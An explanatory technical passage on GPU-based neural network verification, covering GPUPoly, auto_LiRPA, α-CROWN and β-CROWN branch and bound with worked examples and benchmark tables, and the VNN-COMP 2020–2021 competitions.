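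DeepPoly also began on CPUs. Singh and colleagues noted that its calculations for different neurons are independent and could run in parallel on CPUs or GPUs. On a 10-core CPU, they proved that a small network recognises one image of a 3 after small changes to its pixels and any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. The set of rotated images is too irregular for a single box, so they covered it with 220 boxes and ran DeepPoly on each, which took five and a half minutes in total. Analysing one image on a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden units took an average of 400 seconds on a 14-core machine.

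### GPUPoly

Müller and colleagues wrote GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, in C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. GPUPoly adds two ways to avoid unnecessary work.

A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small window of the layer before, so most entries of A and W are zero. Using this structure saves the time and memory wasted by treating them as full matrices. If a layer has 32,768 neurons and the pass reaches another of the same size, the full matrix A has about a billion entries and takes up 4.3 GB in single precision. Müller and colleagues report that existing GPU implementations ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons.

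The window grows in a predictable way as the pass moves back. If it is w neurons wide and the next layer back uses a filter of width q that moves s positions at a time, the new width is

(w − 1)s + q

For example, a neuron depends on a 3 × 3 window after one step through a 3 × 3 filter, and on a 4 × 4 window after a further step through a 2 × 2 filter. GPUPoly stores only the coefficients inside the window, as a small dense block for each neuron, so the GPU still does dense arithmetic. The CPU version of DeepPoly also skipped zeros, but it stored the remaining coefficients as lists of positions and values, which do not suit processors that apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

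GPUPoly also stops the backward analysis early for neurons it has shown to be stable, because tighter bounds on a stable neuron's input cannot improve its relaxation. It begins with an interval pass, removes the rows of all neurons that this pass shows to be stable, and periodically rechecks the remaining rows during the backward analysis. According to a poster by Serre, Müller and colleagues, also titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, the interval pass takes on the order of LN² operations for L layers of N neurons, while the full backward analysis takes on the order of L²N³.

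Every coefficient in GPUPoly is a small interval that allows for rounding error. This keeps the proofs valid in floating-point arithmetic but more than doubles the number of operations. Using intervals also rules out the standard matrix libraries, so Müller and colleagues had to write their own matrix multiplication.

GPUPoly ran on a V100, and the CPU version of DeepPoly ran on a 14-core Xeon. The images come from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. "Provable" training minimises a bound on the worst-case error, and "adversarial" training trains the network on adversarial examples. The table counts only images the network classified correctly. The times are medians per image, and the CPU times come from a smaller sample of images.

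| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Proved | GPUPoly | DeepPoly on CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | normal | 8/255 | 7,291 of 9,844 | 9.06 ms | 8.3 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | normal | 8/255 | 8,885 of 9,901 | 266 ms | 271 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | provable | 8/255 | 2,838 of 4,615 | 4.54 ms | 309 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | adversarial | 1/500 | 648 of 823 | 397 s | – |
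| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | provable | 8/255 | 268 of 372 | 16.9 ms | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,000 | provable | 8/255 | 229 of 356 | 34.5 ms | – |

Müller and colleagues emphasise the last result, a proof for a network of almost a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds. That speed depends heavily on how the network was trained. The two ResNet18 networks share an architecture and ran on the same GPU, but the adversarially trained one took more than 20,000 times as long. Provable training leaves few neurons unstable, so GPUPoly can skip almost the whole backward pass. When early stopping fails on such a network, the run can take orders of magnitude longer than the median. Provable training also lowers accuracy. The provably trained ResNet34 classified only 356 of 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 823 for the adversarially trained ResNet18.

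Müller and colleagues say that GPUPoly is up to 250 times faster than DeepPoly on a CPU for normally trained networks, but the medians they list imply a factor of 900 to 1,900. For provably trained networks, the factor reaches 68,000. The V100's peak throughput was only about ten times that of a multicore CPU, so the chip cannot account for most of the speedup.

The fully connected digit classifier in the first row needs about 9 billion operations by the count above. DeepPoly took 8.3 seconds, or roughly 1 billion operations per second, although a CPU of the period could perform more than a thousand times as many on dense work. GPUPoly performed about 1 trillion per second if it skipped nothing, a fifteenth of the V100's peak. The NumPy version of CROWN performed at least 3 billion per second by the same count on a single thread, more than DeepPoly achieved on 14 cores. A CPU program built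 on dense matrix products would therefore probably have closed much of the gap between DeepPoly and GPUPoly. GPUPoly's speedup came partly from the GPU and partly from two changes that a CPU program could also have made, reorganising the calculation into dense blocks and skipping work.

### auto_LiRPA

Xu and colleagues took a more general approach with auto_LiRPA (automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). They built it on PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, and used PyTorch's existing GPU routines for the matrix products.

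Earlier programs of this kind needed new derivations and code for each type of network. auto_LiRPA works on any computational graph, in which each node is an operation such as a matrix product, an addition or an activation function. Each type of operation has a rule that converts a linear bound on its result into a linear bound on its inputs. The backward pass starts at the output and visits a node only after all the nodes that use its result. If a node feeds several branches, as in a residual network, auto_LiRPA adds the coefficients from those branches. PyTorch computes gradients in much the same way, so a user can give auto_LiRPA an ordinary PyTorch model and get bounds without rewriting it.

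A bound pass differs from a gradient pass mainly in the amount of data. A gradient pass starts from one number, the training loss, whereas a bound pass carries one row of coefficients for every quantity it has to bound. Xu and colleagues measure computation in multiples of r, the amount needed to run the network once.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | r |
| Intervals for hidden neurons, backward pass for the outputs | r × number of outputs |
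| Backward pass for all neurons (CROWN) | r × number of neurons |
| Linear bounds passed forwards from the input | r × number of inputs |

The estimates of computation leave out constant factors. The second method needs much less computation than full CROWN for a classifier with ten outputs and thousands of neurons, and Xu and colleagues used it for training. They reduced the computation further by treating the training loss as the network's output, so that only one row has to be propagated backward instead of one per class. On a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 12 seconds with ordinary training on four consumer GPUs. Training with bounds took 56 seconds without this change and 33 seconds with it. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training with bounds but without this change ran out of memory on all four networks they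 tried.

The method that needs less computation produces bounds that are too loose for networks not trained for it. In the experiments of Müller and colleagues, GPUPoly proved 20,695 properties on the three normally trained image classifiers, while the other method proved none and had no protection against rounding errors.

These methods reached GPUs early because they were used in training, which already ran on GPUs. Training a network to be provably robust requires recomputing its bounds at every step. Xu and colleagues compared eight implementations of interval and linear bounds in 2020. Two of them, Fast-Lin and the original CROWN, ran only on CPUs, and a third used a GPU for part of its work. By then, the GPU software needed for bound propagation existed, although much of it was written to train networks rather than to verify existing ones.

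### What fixed lines leave unproved

The backward pass cannot prove the property in the two-input example, even though the property is true. It must also fail to prove some true properties on larger networks, but a count of unproved images does not show how often. For example, GPUPoly left 2,553 of the 9,844 images unproved on the fully connected digit classifier, but some of those images may have real counterexamples.

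Running an attack as well as computing bounds narrows the range of possible error rates. On their best provably trained CIFAR-10 network, Xu and colleagues found that 64.31% of the test images were misclassified with or without an attack, and they proved that at most 66.62% could be. That left only about 2.3% of the images undecided, but the network misclassified more than half of the test images even without an attack. They also tested a normally trained sentiment classifier that used an LSTM, an older type of network. It classified 84.9% of sentences correctly, but none of the methods they tried could prove even 1% of the sentences robust to replacing a single word with a synonym.

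Part of the looseness comes from choosing the lower lines by a fixed rule. Xu and colleagues work through a small network with two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)
h₃ = max(0, 4h₁ − 2h₂)
h₄ = max(0, 2h₁ + h₂)
f = −2h₃ + h₄

They set every unstable neuron's lower line to 0. Only the line for h₂, whose input lies between −10 and 18, affects the lower bound on f. The table shows the lower bound that other slopes would give if the bounds on the hidden neurons stayed the same.

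| Method | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −56 |
| Backward pass, slope 0 for h₂ | −42 |
| Backward pass, slope 1 for h₂ (smallest area) | −66 |
| Backward pass, best slope for h₂ (about 0.08) | −40.7 |
| True minimum | −33 |

The slope with the smallest area is the best choice for the neuron in isolation, but it gives a worse result here than plain intervals because the area doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses that neuron. GPUPoly reduces this problem by also computing a bound at each layer on the way back and keeping the best one. Since auto_LiRPA's bounds are ordinary PyTorch calculations, a program can also compute their gradient with respect to the slopes and improve the slopes step by step, as α-CROWN does.

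Even the best slope leaves a gap of almost 8 in this example, and a verifier that uses only one pair of lines per neuron has to split the problem to close the gap.

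## α-CROWN and β-CROWN: replacing the linear program in branch and bound

Solving linear programs (LPs) was the main bottleneck in branch and bound on CPUs. A CROWN backward pass takes about a hundredth as long as solving an LP, according to a poster for *Fast and Complete*. The paper describes a verifier that keeps the branch-and-bound search but computes almost all of its bounds with backward passes on a GPU.

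Bound propagation with fixed slopes cannot directly replace the linear program, because its bounds are too loose to close enough branches and its backward pass ignores part of the information in a split. α-CROWN tightens the bounds by optimizing the slopes, and β-CROWN adds the missing split constraints to the backward pass.

### Tuning the slopes by gradient ascent

A network with one input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show both problems:

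f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1.5

The task is to prove that f is positive. The second neuron is stable because x + 1 is never negative, so f equals |x| + 0.5 and its true minimum is 0.5. The first neuron is unstable and has a positive coefficient, so the backward pass replaces it with its lower line αx:

f ≥ 2αx − (x + 1) + 1.5 = (2α − 1)x + 0.5

The minimum of the right-hand side over the interval is 0.5 − |2α − 1|. CROWN's smallest-area rule leaves a tie between α = 0 and α = 1, and both give −0.5, which is too low to prove the property. Setting α = 0.5 raises the bound to 0.5, which is enough. An LP solver also finds 0.5, because it can use both lower sides of the triangle at once.

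α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. At α = 0, the minimum lies at x = 1, and raising α by a small amount raises the bound by twice that amount. The gradient is therefore 2, and a step of size 0.25 takes α straight to 0.5. If a step takes a slope below 0 or above 1, the program moves it back to the nearer end of that range. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop after any number of steps. The verifier in *Fast and Complete* takes 100 steps for the original problem and at most 10 for each later batch of subproblems. It uses auto_LiRPA for the bounds, so PyTorch supplies the gradients.

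If the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed and there are no splits, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle LP. A slope α weights the triangle's two lower sides, 0 and z, by 1 − α and α. The LP's dual variables, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the optimum, describe the same weights.

α-CROWN can also do better than this LP. An LP solver has to treat the hidden bounds l and u as fixed numbers, since the problem would no longer be linear if they could vary. In α-CROWN, the hidden bounds depend on the slopes in earlier layers. A gradient step can tighten them, which shrinks the triangles in later layers. In one example from *Fast and Complete*, the bound started far below the LP's value and quickly overtook it. A new LP built from the improved hidden bounds was slightly tighter again.

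### Bounding subproblems in batches

The open subproblems of a search tree share the same network weights and differ only in which neurons the search has split and in the resulting bounds, so a program can stack them into one batch. Earlier searches usually split one subproblem at a time. The verifier in *Fast and Complete* takes up to 400 from its list, splits each one and bounds all the resulting subproblems together. If the property is true, this wastes almost no work, because the search has to close every open subproblem eventually.

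Bunel, De Palma and colleagues had already run branch and bound on a GPU by a different method in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020). They split the triangle LP into one piece per layer. Neighbouring pieces each get their own copy of the variables they share, and multipliers penalise any disagreement between the copies. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Within a piece, the best value for an unstable neuron lies at one of the triangle's three corners, so the program only has to compare three numbers. The rest of the computation uses the same matrix operations as running the network forwards and backwards, and one GPU could handle several hundred LPs at once.

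On a small CIFAR-10 network, this method averaged 369 seconds per property, while the same search with Gurobi on one CPU averaged 1,589 seconds. Bunel and colleagues acknowledged that comparing a GPU with a CPU might seem unfair, but argued that parallelism was a large part of their method's advantage.

*Fast and Complete* reports experiments on three CIFAR-10 networks called Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244 ReLUs) and Deep (3,756 ReLUs). Each property states that no perturbation up to a given size makes the network score one particular wrong class above the correct one. The verifier ran on one core of an Intel i7-7700K and a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU, with a limit of one hour per property. The main baseline was BaBSR, the LP-based search of Bunel, Lu and colleagues. Another used a trained neural network to choose the splits. The table shows average times and, in brackets, the share of properties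 that timed out, where the paper gives it.

| Method | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP search (BaBSR) | 522 s (0%) | 2,875 s (35%) | 3,326 s (50%) | 2,855 s (54%) |
| LP search with learned splits | 207 s (0%) | 1,255 s (16%) | 1,642 s (19%) | 1,846 s (18%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 16 s (0%) | 628 s (13%) | 511 s (11%) | 230 s (4%) |
| Fast and Complete | 12 s (0%) | 634 s (13%) | 375 s (9%) | 82 s (2%) |
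| Same, with fixed slopes | 587 s | 3,014 s | 3,457 s | 2,999 s |
| Same, one split at a time | 94 s | 1,384 s | 737 s | 287 s |

The last two rows help to separate the effect of the method from that of the hardware. With fixed slopes, the batched GPU search was slightly slower than the LP search on a CPU, because its bounds were so loose that processing subproblems quickly did not help. With tuned slopes but no batching, the search was two to ten times faster than the LP search, and batching made it another two to eight times faster.

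*Fast and Complete* also includes runs without a GPU. On a single CPU core, the verifier was much faster than BaBSR and about as fast as the search with learned splits, which needed a GPU for its neural network. Adding cores reduced the time, but eight cores were far slower than one core with a GPU, especially on Wide and Deep.

### What the backward pass ignores about a split

Splitting a neuron makes its ReLU linear and restricts the inputs. In the active case, the ReLU becomes z, and the subproblem includes only inputs with z ≥ 0. The backward pass uses the linear ReLU, but at the end it still minimises over the whole input box.

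In the one-input example, the active case requires x ≥ 0 and turns f into x + 0.5, so the minimum over the allowed inputs is 0.5. The backward pass still minimises over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and gets −0.5. Before the split, it could reach 0.5 by tuning the neuron's slope, but the slope is now fixed. The verifier can keep the older bound, which remains valid for the subproblem, but the split does not improve it.

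With a single input, the program could clip the interval to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, but clipping does not work in general. Suppose two inputs both lie between −1 and 1 and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The split cuts the square of possible inputs along its diagonal, leaving a triangle with corners at (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). The smallest box containing this triangle is the original square, so clipping changes nothing. With images, a split on a hidden neuron usually involves many inputs. In later layers, the boundary of the split is not flat.

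Ignoring the restriction is sometimes harmless. In the two-input example whose proof needed five LPs, backward passes alone give the same bound as the LP at all five nodes. In other cases, however, the search can never finish. *Fast and Complete* gives an example with two neurons that both receive x, again between −1 and 1, and the output

f = max(0, x) − max(0, x)

This is always 0, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems. In two of them, the neurons have the same phase and the bound is 0. In the other two, one neuron is active and the other is inactive, which is possible only at x = 0. The backward pass does not account for this, so it minimises x or −x over the whole interval and gets −1, and there are no neurons left to split.

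LPs can include the restrictions, so the verifier in *Fast and Complete* falls back on an LP solver when its list of open subproblems reaches 12,000. If the LP closes a subproblem, the verifier also tries to close the parent with an LP, because closing the parent removes every subproblem beneath it.

Lagrangian decomposition also enforces the splits, but *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it typically needs hundreds of iterations to come close to the LP's value. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) describes a solver for a relaxation tighter than the triangle relaxation. This tighter relaxation can have exponentially many constraints, so the solver works with a small "active set" of them and enlarges it when there is time for a better bound. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra computation cancels out the benefit of the tighter relaxation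 in most settings.

### Adding the split to the function

Wang and colleagues found a way to enforce splits within the backward pass itself. Suppose a subproblem requires z ≥ 0 for some neuron, and let β be any number that is at least 0. For every input in the subproblem, βz is at least 0, and therefore

f(x) ≥ f(x) − βz(x)

The minimum of f over the subproblem is then at least the minimum of f − βz over the subproblem. This is at least the minimum of f − βz over the whole input box, since enlarging a set cannot raise the minimum. The backward pass can bound this last minimum because the box is the only remaining constraint. For an inactive split, which requires z ≤ 0, the same argument works with f + βz.

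The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, which turns a constraint into a penalty. Inputs outside the subproblem have a negative z, so the term −βz raises the function there and makes the minimum less likely to fall on an input that the split excludes. The bound is valid for every β ≥ 0, so a poor choice of β only loosens it.

In the active case of the one-input example, the function becomes

x + 0.5 − βx = (1 − β)x + 0.5

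and its minimum over the interval is 0.5 − |1 − β|. With β = 0, this is the old bound of −0.5. With β = 1, it is 0.5, the true minimum over x ≥ 0. With β = 3, it is −1.5, which is valid but useless. The inactive case gives the same formula, so β = 1 closes both halves. In the example with two identical neurons, a multiplier of 1 on one of the neurons raises the bound in each contradictory subproblem from −1 to 0, and the proof goes through without an LP.

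A deeper network needs one multiplier for each split neuron. The backward pass adds the new terms when it reaches the layer that contains those neurons, and then carries them back to the input with everything else. In the notation used for CROWN, the step through a layer becomes

a_new = (a ⊙ s + β ⊙ e)W
d_new = d + a·t + (a ⊙ s + β ⊙ e)·b

where e contains −1 for each neuron split as active, +1 for each neuron split as inactive and 0 for the rest. Setting β to zero gives CROWN again. The change adds one vector to the coefficients at each layer, so the matrix products, and therefore the fit with the GPU, stay the same.

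The program tunes α and β together by gradient ascent, resetting any negative multiplier to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, with fixed bounds on the hidden neurons, the best α and β give the exact optimum of the triangle LP with the split constraints included. The bound is a reformulation of that LP's dual problem, in which every feasible point gives a lower bound, so β-CROWN can stop as soon as the bound is above zero. An LP solver normally works towards the exact optimum.

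Multipliers also expose subproblems that contain no inputs at all. Suppose one split requires x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and another requires x + 0.5 ≤ 0. With the same multiplier β on both, the added terms are

−β(x − 0.5) + β(x + 0.5) = β

and the bound rises without limit as β grows. The verifier closes the subproblem once the bound passes zero, just as it would close any other.

### The search loop

This version of the complete search follows the algorithm that Wang and colleagues give, with the property written as f > 0.

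```
bound f over the whole input set, tuning α for the output
    and for the hidden neurons
if the lower bound is above 0: return "proved"
open = [the whole problem]

while open is not empty:
    take up to n subproblems out of open
    choose one unstable neuron in each
    children = the active case and the inactive case of each

    for all children at once, on the GPU:
        repeat 20 times:
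            run the backward pass to get the lower bounds
            move α and β along the gradient of the bounds
            clip α to [0, 1] and β to [0, infinity)
        run the network on the input that minimises each bound

    if the network gives f < 0 for any of these inputs:
        return that input as a counterexample
    put the children with lower bounds of 0 or less into open
    if time or memory has run out: return "unknown"

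return "proved"
```

The input that minimises a bound may lie outside its subproblem, but it is always in the original input set, so it is a real counterexample if the network violates the property there.

When a subproblem has no unstable neurons left, a case the loop leaves out, only the multipliers remain to be tuned. The bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so the ascent cannot get stuck in a local maximum, and with suitable step sizes it converges to the subproblem's exact minimum. This makes the method complete without an LP solver. Wang and colleagues note that the verifier usually finishes or runs out of time well before it reaches such a subproblem.

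Tuning the hidden bounds takes much more computation than tuning the output bound. Every hidden neuron could have its own α and β for every unstable neuron in the layers before it, so the number of variables would grow as L²d² for L layers of d neurons. A network with six layers of 500 neurons would need roughly 9 million variables. Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share one set of α and β, so the number grows as L²d, which is about 18,000 for the same network.

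Recomputing the hidden bounds for every subproblem took too long in the β-CROWN experiments, so the verifier computed them once, at the root of the tree, and afterwards updated only the bounds of the split neurons. The resulting bounds were looser than recomputed ones, but on most networks processing subproblems faster helped more than tighter bounds would have. Within the tree, β-CROWN's bounds could therefore be no tighter than those from an LP that used the same hidden bounds. Its advantage over earlier LP-based searches came from better bounds at the root and from speed.

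The loop works with any rule for choosing which neuron to split. BaBSR's rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) presents filtered smart branching (FSB), which uses such estimates only to shortlist splits, then computes actual bounds for those splits and picks the neuron with the largest improvement. The paper combines FSB with Lagrangian decomposition in a GPU verifier called BaDNB and reports average verification times up to 50 times shorter than those of earlier complete verifiers.

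### Results on the CIFAR-10 networks

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on 100 properties for each of the same three networks, with the same one-hour limit. They used one core of an AMD Ryzen 9 5950X and an RTX 3090, a newer and faster consumer GPU than the one in the earlier experiments. They took 1,024 subproblems from the list at a time. The table again shows average times, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

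| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP search (BaBSR), CPU | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition, GPU | 808 s (20%) | 506 s (10%) | 266 s (4%) |
| Fast and Complete, GPU | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| Active sets, GPU | 382 s (7%) | 166 s (3%) | 190 s (2%) |
| BaDNB, GPU | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR's rule, GPU | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
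| β-CROWN with FSB, GPU | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

The times for the other verifiers come from their own developers, who used different machines, so small differences mean little. The gap between β-CROWN and the LP search is too large to be explained by the difference in machines. Wang and colleagues report a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude. The average times give speedups of 20 times on Base, 37 times on Wide and 483 times on Deep, but these understate the gap because the LP search ran out of time on more than a third of the properties. β-CROWN solved over 90% of the properties within 10 seconds each.

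On Base, the gain came from speed rather than from a smaller tree. β-CROWN processed about 1,760 subproblems per second, roughly 4,000 times as many as the LP search, which processed about 0.4. It explored 208,000 subproblems per property on average, compared with about 1,000 for the LP search. On Deep, β-CROWN also benefited from a smaller tree, with 41 subproblems compared with 401.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on Wide with parts switched off. Verification took an average of 149 seconds when they tuned only the slopes, 89 when they tuned only the multipliers that enforce the splits, and 78 when they tuned both. Enforcing the splits therefore saved more time than choosing the best slopes.

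### The same method on a CPU

The most direct evidence about the role of the hardware comes from running β-CROWN, with FSB, on the same properties without a GPU.

| Hardware | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CPU core | 249 s (4%) | 178 s (4%) | 47 s (0%) |
| 4 CPU cores | 228 s (4%) | 173 s (4%) | 45 s (0%) |
| 16 CPU cores | 223 s (4%) | 172 s (4%) | 44 s (0%) |
| 1 GPU | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

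On one core, β-CROWN was 9 times faster than the LP search on Base, 16 times faster on Wide and 58 times faster on Deep. Moving it to the GPU made it a further 2.1, 2.3 and 8.3 times faster, respectively. By this measure, most of the speedup came from the algorithm. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the good performance "does not only come from GPU acceleration". The speedups attributed to the algorithm are only approximate because they also include the effects of a better branching rule and a different CPU.

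The averages for Base and Wide understate the GPU's effect, though, because they consist mostly of timeouts. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, the three properties that timed out on the GPU contribute 108 seconds to the 118-second average on Base. The properties that each version solved took an average of about 110 seconds on one core and 11 on the GPU. On Wide, the figures are about 35 and 6 seconds. The GPU therefore solved properties roughly 5 to 10 times faster on all three networks.

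The difference in throughput was even larger, with the GPU processing about 56 times as many subproblems per second as one CPU core on Base and 97 times as many on Wide. This did not lead to a similar increase in solved properties, because the search tree can double in size with each additional split. On Base, the GPU solved only one more property out of 100 than the CPU.

The experiment may also overstate or understate the GPU's advantage. Sixteen cores were barely faster than one, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to limits in PyTorch. A program written for multicore CPUs might have done better, as the experience with DeepPoly and GPUPoly suggests. But these networks are very small, and Wang and colleagues expect the GPU to have a larger advantage on bigger ones.

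### Stopping early, and the comparison with semidefinite programming

A branch-and-bound search produces a valid bound even if it does not finish, because the lowest bound among the open subproblems is always a lower bound for the whole problem. A fast complete verifier can therefore also serve as an incomplete one, and its bound improves with time, unlike a CROWN bound with fixed slopes. On a small convolutional digit classifier, CROWN proved that 15.8% of the images were classified correctly and robustly. β-CROWN proved this for 72.7%, in an average of 7 seconds per image. Attacks showed that the true figure was at most 73.2%.

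The tightest incomplete verifiers of the time used semidefinite programming (SDP). They start from an exact description of the ReLU,

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) ≤ 0

and relax the products in it. In place of the products of pairs of values, the relaxation uses the entries of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. This keeps information about how neurons vary together, which the triangle relaxation loses by treating each ReLU separately.

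Standard SDP solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) presents SDP-FO, a solver whose memory use grows only linearly. SDP-FO is designed for GPUs and similar chips and mainly uses forward and backward passes. On one CIFAR-10 network that was not specifically trained for verification, it proved 39.6% of images robust, compared with 5.8% for an LP.

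SDP-FO takes two to three hours on a GPU to check a single property. Wang and colleagues estimated that 200 images with ten classes each would need 5,400 GPU hours, so they took its results from the original paper instead of rerunning it. The table compares SDP-FO with β-CROWN on three networks by the share of images proved robust and the average time per image. The LP row uses hidden-layer bounds computed with tuned slopes.

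| Method | MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% (0.1 s) | 21.5% (0.5 s) | 23.5% (0.4 s) |
| Triangle LP | 14.0% (40 s) | 21.5% (977 s) | 25.0% (95 s) |
| SDP-FO | 43.4% (over 20 h) | 32.8% (over 25 h) | 39.6% (over 25 h) |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 70.5% (21 s) | 46.5% (32 s) | 41.5% (50 s) |
| Upper limit from attacks | 76.5% | 65.0% | 53.0% |

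β-CROWN was more than a thousand times faster on all three networks and proved more images robust. The small lead on CNN-A-Mix may not be meaningful, since the CIFAR-10 results for SDP-FO come from 500 images and the others from 200. On CNN-B-Adv, attacks and proofs together still leave 18.5% of the images undecided.

SDP-FO and β-CROWN both ran on GPUs, so GPU access cannot explain this gap. SDP-FO spends hours tightening one relaxation of the whole problem. β-CROWN uses a looser relaxation but applies it to a very large number of subproblems, each with fewer unstable neurons than the original. The triangle LP in the table uses essentially the same kind of relaxation as β-CROWN without splitting, and it proves far fewer images robust.

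CPU solvers were still useful on very small networks. For four fully connected digit classifiers with 100 or 200 neurons per layer, Wang and colleagues ran Gurobi's MIP solver on 16 CPU threads to tighten the bounds on some hidden neurons before the search began. They gave Gurobi 80% of the time budget and β-CROWN the rest.

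## The 2020 and 2021 competitions: the first ranking on hardware of equal cost

The published comparisons of β-CROWN with other verifiers mix run times measured on several teams' machines. The researchers who started VNN-COMP in 2020 wanted all teams to work on the same problems, and in 2021 they also offered every team the same choice of hardware.

### 2020: eight teams on their own machines

Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson chaired the first VNN-COMP in July 2020. Their call for participation described a friendly event without rankings, intended mainly for sharing benchmarks. Eighteen teams expressed interest, but only eight submitted a tool. The Marabou team dropped out, as did the team developing auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN later used for its bounds.

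There were five benchmarks, each a set of related instances, and only one team attempted them all. The teams ran their own tools on machines with 4 to 40 CPUs and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so Brix and colleagues consider the results incomparable.

OVAL, a team from Oxford, probably used a GPU in 2020, although Brix and colleagues write in the same review that all teams "started out using only CPUs in 2020". OVAL's entry combined Lagrangian decomposition, which Bunel and colleagues had designed to suit GPUs, with a trained neural network that chose the splits. It took an average of 662, 280 and 95 seconds per property on the Base, Wide and Deep networks. De Palma and colleagues later ran a version of the same combination on a GPU and measured 634, 275 and 88 seconds. A CPU run would hardly have come so close to these times.

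Three other teams certainly used CPUs. De Palma and colleagues list these teams' machines and their results on two convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with a five-minute limit per property.

| Verifier | CPU | Timeouts, network with 16,643 ReLUs | Timeouts, network with 49,411 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 8 cores | 23% | 34% |
| ERAN | 10 cores | 28% | 41% |
| nnenum | 40 cores | 29% | 39% |

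VeriNet had the fewest cores and the fewest timeouts. De Palma and colleagues' GPU verifier, BaDNB, timed out on only 5% and 14% of the same properties, but its time limit was an hour per property.

nnenum was the best tool on ACAS Xu. According to its documentation, it was the only one to settle all 186 instances, each in less than 10 seconds. Three years earlier, Reluplex had needed hours for some of these properties and had failed on others. SAIL (2020), the Imperial College group that developed VeriNet and the MIP-based verifier Venus, reported that both tools were among the top performers on several benchmarks.

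### How nnenum and VeriNet work

Stanley Bak, who joined the competition's organisers in 2021, developed nnenum. Instead of computing bounds on a single output, nnenum follows a whole set of inputs through the network. It describes the set as all points of the form

c + Vα, where α satisfies a list of linear constraints

This description is called a star set. A layer with weights W and biases b turns c into Wc + b and V into WV, and leaves the constraints on α unchanged. If a neuron is unstable, nnenum can split the set in two, adding the constraint for the active phase to one set and the opposite constraint, for the inactive phase, to the other. Splitting is exact, but the number of sets can double at every unstable neuron.

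An early version checked whether a neuron was unstable by solving two LPs, one for its smallest input and one for its largest. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) identifies these LPs as the bottleneck and describes several ways to avoid them.

The first is to run one concrete input from the set through the network. If the neuron receives a positive value, its upper bound must be above zero, so one LP, for the lower bound, is enough.

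The second is to describe the set with a zonotope, which takes less computation, before calling the LP solver. A zonotope has the same form as a star set, but each entry of α only has to lie within a fixed range. The smallest and largest inputs to a neuron can then be computed from a sum of absolute values, much as in interval bound propagation. If both have the same sign, the neuron needs no LP.

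Zonotopes become less accurate after a split because they cannot represent the new constraint. To compensate, nnenum shrinks the ranges of α where the constraint allows. Suppose α₁ and α₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and a split requires α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1. Neither value can then be negative, so both ranges shrink to between 0 and 1.

Instead of splitting an unstable neuron, nnenum can use the triangle relaxation and keep a single set. By 2021, it combined three types of zonotope with triangle relaxations and spread the case splits over the CPU's cores.

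VeriNet, developed by Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio, is closer to the GPU verifiers because it uses symbolic interval propagation, a form of bound propagation in which the upper and lower bounds are parallel, as in Fast-Lin. It passes the resulting relaxation to an LP solver and splits neurons if the LP does not settle the property. When choosing which neuron to split, it also estimates how the split would affect the relaxations in later layers. It uses gradient-based search to find counterexamples.

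### The rules of 2021

Twelve teams took part in 2021, and the organisers ran all the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team chose either a machine with 48 virtual CPUs or one with a V100 GPU, both of which cost about $3 an hour. The competition therefore compared verifiers on hardware of similar price but different computing power.

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) sets out the scoring rules. A correct answer earned 10 points, or only 1 if random tests or a simple attack could find a counterexample. A wrong answer lost 100 points. The fastest tool on each instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1. Any time below one second counted as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal, so several tools could receive the same bonus.

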